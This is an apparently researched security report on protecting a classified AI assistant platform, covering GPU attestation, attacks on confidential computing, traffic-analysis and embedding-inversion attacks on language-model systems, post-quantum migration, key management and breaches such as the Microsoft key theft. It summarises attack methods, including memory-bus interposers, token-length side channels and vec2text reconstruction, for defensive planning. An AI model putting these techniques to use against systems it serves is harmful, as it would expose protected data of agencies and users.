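Encrypted memory is little help if the machine started with tampered software. Remote attestation lets a customer check this before sending any data. For an H100, Gu and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

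1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its built-in software. It then derives a signing key from the secret and from hashes of that software.
3. A checking program in the protected virtual machine collects a chain of certificates that links the signing key to NVIDIA. It also asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
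4. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as software or settings.
5. The checking program gets NVIDIA's signed list of correct values and compares them with the report.
6. If everything matches, the virtual machine can allow the GPU to start work.

The main processor produces a similar report about the virtual machine, and the customer should check both reports. An agency could then release the key to its retrieval store only to machines that pass. A disconnected site would need local copies of NVIDIA's lists, because it can't contact NVIDIA during the third and fifth steps.

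Attestation shows that a machine started with the expected software, but that software may still have faults. If the approved version of the platform has a broken label filter, it will pass attestation every time. Attestation also won't detect a prompt injection, which changes what the model reads but not the measured software.

### What the protection costs

Published estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with protection on and off. With well-tuned software, protection reduced the output of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs by about 1–3%. With standard software the loss was often 30–40%, and the loss for training on eight GPUs was 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they explain in detail what causes the slowdown.

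Most of the avoidable delay comes from sending the GPU many small instructions. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a simulated step of text generation, the server sent 181 instructions, and protection raised the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. Bundling the instructions into one package cut the protected time to 2,589 microseconds, compared with 2,500 unprotected.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a larger loss on a rented H100. Protection reduced the total output of two small models by about 15% and 17%, and made users wait 22% and 28% longer for the first word. (The paper gives the output differences as 17.7% and 21.1% because it measures how much faster the models ran without protection.) It suggests reserving 15–25% more capacity for similar systems. The Pentagon already lacks computing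 capacity, so it would probably want to tune the software first.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections since 2025. Four of their attacks show how much access an attacker needs.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server and control of its operating system | Stole an Intel signing key and forged attestation reports |
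| DDRop | One brief visit to the server, then control of its hypervisor and start-up software | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and start-up software, plus a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed protected memory and forged attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Recovered a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine on an AMD processor |

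In TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processor always encrypted identical data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could match repeated patterns to work out a secret key while the processor was using it. They then ran AI software with no protection and passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from another computer.

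*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from only $159 in parts, that stops chosen writes from reaching memory, so the old contents stay in place. Those contents still decrypt correctly, and the processor can't detect that they are out of date. Once somebody has installed the device, the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack through software.

Mior and Skyfall, two attacks made public in November 2026, let a rogue cloud host steal secrets without opening the server. In tests on one AMD chip, Mior exposed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD planned to give server makers firmware fixes for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

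Some weaknesses may last as long as the hardware. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel has said it cannot fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that the company does not plan to fix TEE.fail because it does not claim that its product resists physical attacks.

These attacks all require control of the server, so someone with only the analyst's account could not carry them out. A dishonest cloud administrator would have that control, and confidential computing is meant to protect data from such a person. An agency should therefore combine confidential computing with guarded buildings and vetted administrators.

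Attestation also does not reliably show which machine a customer has reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can divert a connection to a compromised machine that the customer believes is genuine. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation proof to the connection, and none prevented this. Chuang and colleagues suggest approving individual processors that are known to be in secure places. This should be practical for a government that owns its servers and can record each processor when it arrives.

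### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them:

decrypt(encrypt(a) ⊕ encrypt(b)) = a + b

decrypt(encrypt(a) ⊗ encrypt(b)) = a × b

The symbols ⊕ and ⊗ stand for operations on encrypted numbers. With these, the analyst could in principle send an encrypted question, and the server could run the model and return an encrypted answer without decrypting either.

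Homomorphic encryption is slow because each encrypted number takes up far more space, and each operation takes far more work. Operations also add noise to the encrypted data, so the computer must regularly run a slow procedure to reduce it. Language models use some functions that are not built from addition and multiplication, and engineers have to replace them with long approximations.

Moon, Yoo and colleagues reported in *THOR* (2024) that running the language model BERT on an encrypted text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) took about ten minutes on a single GPU. Newer systems are faster, but BERT has only about 110 million weights. A model with 500 billion weights has about 4,500 times as many, and a chat model has to run again for each token it writes.

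Even a fast version would prevent the server from scanning prompts for attacks or keeping a readable log of them, so the agency would have to do both on the analyst's workstation.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption in transit hides the words of an answer but usually not its size or timing. Most assistants show an answer as they write it, sending each token or small group of tokens as a separate encrypted message. A longer token makes a longer message:

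size of encrypted message = size of text + a fixed amount

Someone watching the cable can record the sizes of encrypted messages and the gaps between them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of answers and identify the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, many times each, mixed with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained software to recognise the topic from encrypted traffic alone. On their main measure, where a perfect classifier scores 100%, the software scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models (the paper's text gives 98%, but its results table does not support this).

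These scores came from a collection in which the sensitive topic was common. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for the same number of models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering without false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. This estimate extrapolates from a much smaller test, so it is less certain than the scores.

An eavesdropper can also learn which model is in use and what it is being used for. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten small models. Their software identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and the type of request, such as coding or summarising, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. It also identified which of ten kinds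 of task a team of AI agents was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy.

The analyst's network would be harder to attack. Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the eavesdropper had labelled examples of the traffic and knew where each conversation began and ended. A spy can't easily collect such examples from a classified assistant, and an encrypted tunnel between bases mixes many people's traffic. But if the assistant uses a commercial model, the spy could practise on the public version.

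Adding random padding to each message lowered the attack's score in one of McDonald and Bar Or's tests from 97.5% to 92.9%. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted this defence. Sending tokens in groups of five or more worked well for most models. Inserting fake messages also helped somewhat, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

An agency can get stronger protection by sending messages of one size at a constant rate, even when nobody is using the assistant. This uses more bandwidth and delays answers, which may be acceptable on a link between two bases.

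### Turning embeddings back into text

Vec2text, a method of recovering text from a stolen embedding, starts with a guess at the text. It converts the guess into an embedding, compares it with the stolen one, and uses the difference to make a better guess. In its best test in 2023, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested vec2text on three embedding models, two of them commercial. They used 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long, and counted a reconstruction as exact only if it matched the original text, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

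| Type of text | OpenAI's model | Mistral's model | GTR-base, an older open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions and requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General questions and requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health questions, which were not medical records, may have scored highest because many follow familiar patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. An intelligence report is probably more like a Wikipedia passage than a health question, and its code names would be hard to guess. But even an inexact reconstruction can do damage, since a spy may need only the name of an airfield and a date. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often reconstructions preserved such details.

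Report passages in a retrieval store are usually much longer than 80 characters, so these percentages don't show how much of D3 a thief could recover. They also come from one attack with a limited number of attempts, and a determined intelligence service might do better.

Every method that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares for reconstructing text from stolen embeddings also requires either access to the embedding model or some texts already matched with their embeddings. One recent method, Zero2Text, needs no training and no matched texts, but the attacker must still query the model. If an agency uses a public embedding model, a thief can download the same one or pay to use it. A private model would make the attack harder, though an insider on the Secret network could still query it.

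Encryption at rest protects embeddings on a stolen disk. But they are readable in the vector store's memory during a search, so an attacker who controls the store can copy them from there.

### Preparing for quantum computers

Two computers setting up an encrypted connection usually use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the data with a cipher such as AES. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use today. AES with 256-bit keys should remain safe, but that would not help if an attacker had recovered the key.

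Data sent today is at risk even though no such computer exists yet. A spy can record the encrypted traffic, including the exchange that set up the key, and store it until a quantum computer is available. Suppose D2 must stay secret for 25 years, the agency needs five years to replace its equipment, and a suitable computer arrives in 14 years. The agency has already left it too late if:

years of secrecy + years to replace equipment > years until the computer arrives

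Here 30 is greater than 14. Replacing the equipment tomorrow would protect new messages but not those the spy had already recorded.

NSA responded in 2022 by announcing a set of algorithms called CNSA 2.0, which Stern (2026) lists in conference slides. ML-KEM-1024 replaces the current methods of agreeing on keys, ML-DSA-87 replaces current digital signatures, and AES-256 stays. The suite also includes two older signature methods, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware.

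The rules apply to national security systems, which include networks that carry classified information. According to NSA (2024), NSA does not use them to tell anyone else which algorithms to choose. The main dates are:

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must support CNSA 2.0, unless NSA states an exception |
| 2030 | All equipment on those systems should be capable of using quantum-resistant algorithms |
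| 2031 | All those systems should actually be quantum-resistant |
| 2035 | NIST proposes to stop allowing the vulnerable public-key methods |

Some products have their own dates. Encryption Consulting, which advises on these changes, gives 2030 for networking equipment and 2033 for cloud services and operating systems. Stern (2025) says that some technologies may follow separate timelines, which could explain why 2033 is later than the general date. High-grade equipment follows different guidance from commercial products.

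An agency buying an AI platform this winter should ask whether every connection in it uses quantum-resistant encryption. The link between bases may use it while the connection from the retrieval store to the model still relies on an older method. The signatures on model files also need replacing, because a spy with a future quantum computer could forge the signature on a new file, though not tamper with one the agency installed years earlier.

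The new algorithms could also have weaknesses. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and nobody has proved that these problems are hard enough. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a different candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The attack shows how suddenly a respected design can fail, but it does not show that ML-KEM is weak, because SIKE used different mathematics. Two layers of encryption would not help if both relied on ML-KEM and somebody broke it. Agencies should therefore choose equipment that can switch algorithms through a software update, and make sure they can deliver that update to isolated networks.

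## How are keys kept, separated, rotated and destroyed?

Key management covers everything an agency does with a key, from creating it to destroying the last copy. It matters because a spy who steals the right key doesn't have to break the encryption. The US government's general guidance is NIST's Special Publication 800-57. NIST's *Key Management Guidelines* lists Revision 5, from May 2020, as the current version, and *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) is a draft of Revision 6. NIST's guidance does not bind operators of classified networks, who follow NSA's rules, but their keys go through the same stages.

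### From creation to destruction

An agency creates a key by generating a random number. A 256-bit key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, but if a faulty generator could produce only a billion of them, an attacker could test every one in minutes. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft of the token guidelines that NIST finalised in September 2026, therefore tells agencies to generate keys inside a validated encryption module. It also asks them to keep an inventory of each key's purpose, location and replacement date.

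Each key should have only one purpose, because different uses can require an agency to keep a key for different lengths of time. Barker and Barker give the example of a key used for both decryption and signing. The agency must keep the key for as long as it needs the data, but should destroy it when its period of use for signing ends, so that nobody can forge new signatures with it.

The agency has to move some keys, for example when several servers share work or when it keeps a backup at another site. NIST says nobody should send a secret key unencrypted, and that at least two people should take part when staff move keys by hand.

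Barker and Barker set separate limits on how long a key may encrypt new data and how long it may decrypt old data. A key might encrypt Secret reports only during 2026 but still be needed to decrypt them in 2051.

If an agency learns that someone has stolen a key, it must revoke the key by telling every system to stop trusting it. No system may use a revoked key to encrypt or sign anything new. Barker and Barker still allow staff to decrypt old files with it under controlled conditions, because the agency could otherwise lose its records.

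At the end of a key's life, the agency has to destroy every copy, including those in backups and archives. Ordinary deletion may leave the key on a disk until something overwrites it. Barker and Barker also warn that a key kept in memory for a long time can leave a lasting trace there.

### Hardware security modules and split custody

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. A server sends data to the HSM to be decrypted or signed, and the HSM returns only the result, so an intruder who copies everything on the server still doesn't have the key.

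However, the intruder can ask the HSM to use the key while they control the server, because their requests carry the right credentials. They lose this ability once the agency shuts them out, whereas a copied key works until the agency revokes it.

NIST's draft requires hardware security modules (HSMs) for token-signing keys on systems where a breach would have a high impact. Where the impact would be moderate, systems may use a secure chip inside the server or confidential computing instead. These can be faster or cheaper than an HSM but have a larger attack surface. HSMs can slow down a busy service because each request has to travel to the device and back. Microsoft has built its own HSM chips into its Azure cloud to avoid this delay.

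An HSM's administrators could misuse it, so agencies split control over their most important keys. Under dual control, two people must approve an operation such as exporting a backup. Another method divides the key itself into shares. In a simplified version, the key is a number K. Software picks a random number a and gives officer number x this share:

share(x) = K + ax

If K is 7 and a is 4, the first three officers receive 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can find the line through their shares and calculate its value at x = 0, which is 7. One officer alone cannot, because many lines pass through a single point. Real schemes use very large numbers and a special form of arithmetic, so that one share reveals nothing about the key. If an agency requires three shares out of five, it can still recover the key when two officers are away, but a spy would have to corrupt three officers to get it.

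### Who holds the keys in a commercial cloud

In an example from NIST's draft, the cloud provider runs the key vaults and HSMs and signs the tokens, while the agency sets the access rules and manages the secrets its own applications use. An agency that wants more control over the keys to its files can choose a different arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can use the key | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
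| The provider creates and manages the key | The provider's systems | Rely on the provider's rules and audits |
| The agency controls a key in the provider's HSM | The provider's systems, when the agency's rules allow it | Withdraw permission and review a log of each use |
| The agency keeps the key in its own HSM outside the cloud | The agency | Refuse any request |

Even the last arrangement doesn't protect D2 while the model is reading it, so the agency still needs confidential computing. Holding the key lets the agency cut off the provider's access later, but it also means the assistant can't open any files if the agency's HSM fails.

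### A key for each file and a key for each label

Envelope encryption lets a few well-guarded keys protect millions of files. A data key encrypts one file, and a master key, which stays in the HSM, encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The platform stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted file, and only someone who can get the HSM to unwrap the key can use it.

In the airfield example, the agency could create one master key for each combination of classification level and group:

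| Document | Data key | Master key | Who may open the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | k1 | M1, for (CUI, no groups) | Everyone on the Secret network |
| D2 | k2 | M2, for (Secret, no groups) | Everyone with a Secret clearance |
| D3 | k3 | M3, for (Secret, KITE) | KITE members with a Secret clearance |

When the analyst asks about the airfield, the retrieval store sends the wrapped k2 and the analyst's token to the key service, the software that controls which requests the HSM carries out. The key service compares the analyst's label with the label of M2, and the HSM unwraps k2. The store then decrypts D2 and erases k2 from its memory. If a bug in the label filter made the store request k3 as well, the key service would reject that request because the analyst doesn't belong to KITE.

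A thief who steals k2 can open D2 but not D3. A thief who steals M2 and the wrapped data keys can open every Secret document that has no group, but not D3. If the whole platform used a single master key, the same theft would expose every document. Sandhu's military example used 21 labels, so an agency with the same labels would need only 21 master keys, one for each label.

Barker and Barker recommend similar limits. They suggest that a data key encrypt no more than one file or disk sector, and that agencies cap the number of data keys each master key wraps.

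This separation still depends on correct labels. If D3 lost its KITE label, the platform would wrap k3 with M2. The store decrypts embeddings to search them, so KITE's embeddings also need their own index, which the platform opens only for KITE members.

### What happens when a key changes

Suppose the Secret collection contains one million files that average five megabytes each, or five terabytes total. Each file's wrapped data key takes up about 60 bytes, so the wrapped keys total about 60 megabytes. To rotate M2, the HSM unwraps each data key with the old master key and wraps it again with the new one. The files don't change, so the HSM processes about 83,000 times less data than re-encrypting them would require.

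To replace the data keys, the platform has to decrypt and re-encrypt every file. An agency needs to do this if it thinks someone has copied the data keys, or if it wants to switch ciphers. It also has to deal with the backups, since the old keys still open them.

Replacing the master key may not be enough after a theft. A thief who copied both the master key M2 and the wrapped data keys can unwrap them on their own computer, whatever the agency does next. If the platform later saved an updated D2 under the same data key, k2, the thief could read the update too. The agency should also ask its supplier what "rotation" means, because some key services use the new master key only for new files and keep the old one for the rest.

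### How an agency chooses the period

NIST's suggested limits depend on what a key does. In this table, the limits for token-signing keys come from the 2025 token draft, and the rest come from Barker and Barker.

| What the key does | Suggested limit |
|---|---|
| Signs tokens for several customers of a cloud provider | 30 days |
| Signs tokens for one customer of a cloud provider | 3 months |
| Signs tokens on an agency's own premises | 1 year |
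| Makes other digital signatures | 1 to 3 years |
| Encrypts heavy traffic on a network link | About a day or a week |
| Encrypts stored data | One file or disk sector |
| Wraps stored data keys | A set number of data keys |

Barker and Barker base their recommended periods of key use mainly on how well agencies guard their keys, not on how long the cipher would resist attack. A two-year period gives an intruder twice as long to reach the key as a one-year period. Agencies should generally choose shorter periods for more sensitive data, and should also consider staff turnover and the number of copies of the key. They often use keys for stored data longer than keys for messages, because keys for stored data take so much work to replace.

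Some ciphers limit how a key can be used. AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, needs a different number, called a nonce, each time a key encrypts something. The nonce doesn't have to be secret, but if a key encrypts two texts with the same nonce, a spy can combine the encrypted texts to cancel out the encryption, leaving a mixture of the two originals. The spy may also be able to forge messages. *AEAD Limits* (Günther, 2026) therefore limits each pair of key and nonce to one use.

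Many systems choose nonces at random from 2⁹⁶ possibilities. After q encryptions there are about q²/2 pairs of nonces, and the chance that any one pair matches is 1/2⁹⁶. The chance of a repeat is therefore roughly:

q²/2 × 1/2⁹⁶ = q²/2⁹⁷

NIST limits each key to 2³² encryptions with random nonces, which is about 4.3 billion. At that point the chance of a repeat is 2⁶⁴/2⁹⁷, or 2⁻³³, about one in 8.6 billion. Suppose an AI platform encrypts 1,000 items a second under one key, including log entries and cached answers. It would reach the limit after:

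2³²/1,000 ≈ 4.3 million seconds ≈ 50 days

The limit is conservative. Even if the platform kept the same key for a year, the chance of a repeat under that key would be only about one in 160 million. But a large cloud may use many thousands of keys, and a single repeat can do serious damage.

A system could count upwards instead of choosing nonces at random, but Gueron points out that tracking the count can be resource-intensive and prone to error. For example, a server restored from yesterday's backup might reuse a day's nonces. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider version of GCM with 192-bit nonces and a limit of 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key. The same platform would need more than 500 million years to reach that limit, but as of June NIST had not yet drafted the standard. In the meantime, envelope encryption helps because a data key that encrypts only one file stays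 far below GCM's current limit.

### What rotation cannot undo

Rotation limits what a thief can later do with an old key. It cannot recover files the thief has already decrypted and copied, or remove D3 from the weights of a model trained on it.

Rotating keys does not help while an attacker controls the key service, because the attacker can ask the service to unwrap data keys with the new master key just as they did with the old one. The agency has to remove the attacker before it changes the keys.

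### Erasing data by destroying its key

If an agency destroys every copy of a file's key, nobody can read the encrypted file, even if copies of the file remain on old disks or in a provider's data centre. This is known as cryptographic erasure. It is fast and works on encrypted copies the agency has lost track of. If KITE closed down, the agency could destroy M3 and make all of KITE's encrypted files unreadable at once.

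Erasing only D3 takes more work. If the agency deletes the wrapped k3 from the retrieval store, copies may remain in backups, and M3 can unwrap any of them. The agency could instead create a new master key for KITE, use it to rewrap every data key except k3, and then destroy M3. It would have to update the wrapped keys in its backups too, or it would lose the backups of every other KITE file.

Destroying k3 affects only data that k3 encrypted. The platform may still hold D3's contents in several other places:

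- cached answers and old conversations
- logs that quote the retrieved passages
- embeddings stored under another key
- summaries that users saved or emailed
- the weights of any model trained on D3

The agency can reduce this problem by encrypting D3's passages and embeddings with k3 as well. Answers are harder to handle because they often mix several documents. If a KITE member's saved answer draws on both D2 and D3, the agency has to delete the whole answer to be sure of erasing D3's part.

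Backups of the keys themselves can also undo the erasure. Barker and Barker treat the loss of a key as a kind of compromise because it can make data unusable. Agencies therefore have good reason to keep spare copies, but one forgotten copy of M3 would make all of KITE's old files readable again.

### The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May 2023 a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to begin reading the email of senior American officials. Investigators linked the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the Chinese government. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private-sector experts.

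Microsoft used the key to sign the tokens that people receive when they log in, not to decrypt data. Its mail service accepted a token if the signature was valid, so the group could sign its own tokens and read a mailbox without the owner's password.

The key was about seven years old when the group used it. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. The company had automated key rotation for business accounts, but staff still changed consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

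A consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes, but Microsoft's mail service for organisations accepted tokens signed with one. Microsoft had set up a shared list of signing keys for consumer and business accounts without properly updating the software that checks tokens to tell the two apart. It also didn't check whether it had issued the tokens itself. Google keeps a database of the tokens it issues wherever it can, so it can reject a forged token even if the signature is valid.

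The group broke into mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written an alert that used a detailed log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied at the time only with a more expensive licence. Ryan Galluzzo, a co-author of NIST's token guidelines, explains in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate.

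Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the group got the key but had not found the answer by the time of the board's report. In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a file that a computer saved when it crashed. It never found such a file containing the key, and it did not correct the statement until March 2024. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred".

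The board also points out that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating its keys, but rotation might not have prevented the attack. Microsoft suspects that the key's theft is connected to the same group's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network. If the group took the key then, later rotation would have invalidated it well before 2023. If the group could still reach Microsoft's keys in 2023, it might have stolen a newer one. Restricting consumer keys to consumer accounts would have protected the government departments in both cases, as long as the group had no business key.

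The board recommended that cloud providers rotate keys automatically and frequently, for example monthly, and keep them in isolated systems such as HSMs. It also recommended separate keys for each customer, which Amazon Web Services and Oracle already used. It said providers should log every use of the isolated systems and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires, so that investigators can find out how a thief got in.

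Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) says that the company now creates, stores and automatically rotates its token-signing keys in HSMs for both its public and US government clouds. *Securing our future* (2025) adds that Microsoft moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines. By November 2025, it had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts. Standard software was checking more than 94% of the business tokens used inside the company, and Microsoft had split many types of signing key into narrower ones.

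*Securing our future* (2026) reported in July that Microsoft had isolated 98.7% of the credentials that an attacker could otherwise use to cross from one of its environments to another. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three of the company's security objectives have reached their targets and three are nearly complete.

These changes address the failures the board identified. Automatic rotation is probably the most important, because the old process depended on staff remembering to rotate keys. But Microsoft could target only the routes it suspects the group used, and unless it has worked out how the key was lost, it cannot be sure it has closed the right one.

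### Frequent rotation and the risk of outages

Microsoft's reason for stopping rotation was understandable. If a mail service doesn't have the new key when the identity system starts using it, it rejects every new token and nobody can log in. On a classified network, this could leave analysts without reports during a crisis. Barker and Barker warn that replacing keys often may do more harm than good if mistakes are likely and an outage would be especially damaging. Changing keys often by hand can also give people more chances to expose them.

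Suppose each manual key rotation has a one in 50 chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage in a year is then about 22% with monthly rotation and 2% with yearly rotation. But a key stolen at a random point in its period remains useful for an average of six months with yearly rotation and about 15 days with monthly rotation. If automation reduced the risk to one in 1,000 per rotation, the yearly chance of an outage with monthly rotation would fall to 1.2%, lower than with yearly manual rotation.

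NIST's draft recommends starting each key change before the old key expires, so that systems accept both keys for a while. The identity system publishes the new key, waits until every service has it and then begins signing with it. It withdraws the old key after the last tokens signed with it have expired. A disconnected site may have to receive its keys by hand, in which case Barker and Barker's advice supports fewer, more tightly controlled key changes.

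A key that can sign tokens for a whole department should change automatically every month. Changing M2 that often would achieve less, because M2 stays inside an HSM and anyone who has already copied the unwrapped data keys can go on using them. Changing M2 yearly is probably enough, provided it stays below its limit on wrapped keys and the agency replaces it immediately after a suspected theft. The agency should rehearse the emergency replacement on a test system, because a team that has never replaced the key is more likely to cause an outage when rushed.

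## Do the layers fail separately or together?

If the label filter breaks and the retrieval store requests D3, the key service can still deny the request to unwrap the document's key. But an intruder who takes over an administrator's account with broad enough permissions may be able to switch off the filter, change the key service's rules and add the analyst to KITE in one afternoon. The value of several layers therefore depends on how often they fail together.

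### How much a shared weakness costs

Suppose three layers protect D3 and an attacker has to defeat all of them. Each layer fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that an attack succeeds is:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Now suppose that one attack in 50 captures an administrator account that opens all three layers. The other 49 still have to defeat the layers one by one:

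1/50 + (49/50 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.021

About one attack in 48 now succeeds, 21 times as many as if the failures were independent. After 50 attacks, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 65%, compared with 5% under independence.

More layers of the same kind barely help. The table shows how many attacks out of 10,000 would succeed.

| Number of layers | Independent failures | One attack in 50 opens every layer |
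|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| 2 | 100 | 298 |
| 3 | 10 | 210 |
| 4 | 1 | 201 |

With the shared weakness, adding a fourth layer reduces successful attacks by only about 4%, while halving the number of captured administrator accounts would reduce them by almost half.

These rates are invented to show the effect. The calculation assumes that attackers don't learn from earlier attempts, that a captured account always works and that nobody catches the intruder between layers. It also adds the captured accounts to the one-in-ten failure rate. If that rate already includes them, the result falls from 2.10% to 2.05%.

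Layers can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some attackers are much better than others. Suppose nine attacks in ten come from amateurs, who defeat each layer once in 100 tries, and the tenth comes from a foreign intelligence service that defeats each layer 91 times in 100. Each layer still fails against one attack in ten on average:

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.91) = 0.1

But the intelligence service defeats all three layers in about 75% (0.91³) of its attacks, so roughly one in 13 of all attacks succeeds. An agency that tested each layer separately and multiplied the results would underestimate this success rate by a factor of 75.

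### What the layers have in common

In the airfield example, several layers depend on the same few parts.

| Shared part | Layers that depend on it | How it could expose D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Zero-trust checks, label filter, key service, agent limits | Someone adds the analyst to KITE, and every layer accepts the change |
| Administrators | Almost all of them | A thief with one account switches off the filter and approves a request for D3's key |
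| Key service | Encryption of files and backups | An intruder with valid credentials asks it to unwrap D3's key |
| Cloud control system | Network segments, servers, storage, access rules | An intruder opens a firewall or copies the whole store |
| Labels | Label filter, choice of master key, agent limits, labelling of answers | A clerk forgets the KITE label, and all four treat D3 as an ordinary Secret report |
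| Suppliers | Every layer that uses the supplier's products | One bad update weakens several layers |

The identity provider confirms who people are and which groups they belong to. The 2023 theft of Microsoft's signing key was an identity provider failure, because a mail service accepted forged tokens signed with the stolen key.

The cloud control plane is the software administrators use to create servers, connect networks and grant permissions. Someone who controls it may not need to defeat the other layers, because they can rebuild them with different settings.

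A data diode shares much less with the other layers. It doesn't use the identity provider, the labels or the keys, so it would still work if an intruder had every password on the Secret network.

### The breach of Cloud One

Reuters reported on 27 November 2026 that intruders had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026). According to the full Reuters text, published by AsiaOne (2026), the breach was discovered within the previous month or so, during work to upgrade the platform. Reuters could not establish who the intruders were, how far they got or whether they stole anything. The Air Force declined to comment on the security of particular systems.

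Everything else about the breach comes from people who spoke anonymously. One said the intruders had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, which this person compared to a universal remote. In theory, that access could have let them see the status of military aircraft or the movement of spare parts, but it is unclear whether they looked.

If that source is right, the outer defences failed and the intruders reached a part of the system that many inner layers share. The inner layers may still have held. For example, if an application encrypted its records with keys kept outside Cloud One, the records might have stayed secret. Monitoring probably failed for a time, since upgrade work seems to have exposed the intruders before any alarm did.

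Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. Using four suppliers protects against a flaw in one company's product, but gives much less protection if a single control plane manages all four. The intruders reached a control plane, but the public reports don't establish whether it managed all four.

The discovery also disrupted the Air Force's software repairs. Sources told Reuters that the Air Force had paused moving office applications to the platform and that updates to existing applications were blocked. Staff therefore couldn't install fixes, just as software makers were disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. An agency that delivers updates through the same control system as everything else may have to choose between leaving an intruder's route open and leaving known flaws in place.

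In 2023 Cloud One's leaders had claimed a "100 per cent success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempts to break in. That figure can include only attempts that someone noticed. Bernstein's follow-up article on 3 December still called the incident a "reported data breach", although Reuters had been unable to establish that any data was taken.

### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira was a computer technician at an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024.

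Clearance and isolation both worked as designed. Teixeira had a Top Secret clearance and an authorised account on a Top Secret network, which no outsider entered. He first typed out what he had read, then took printed documents home and photographed them, so the secrets did not leave over a network connection. Encryption did not stop him because the system was supposed to decrypt documents for people with his access.

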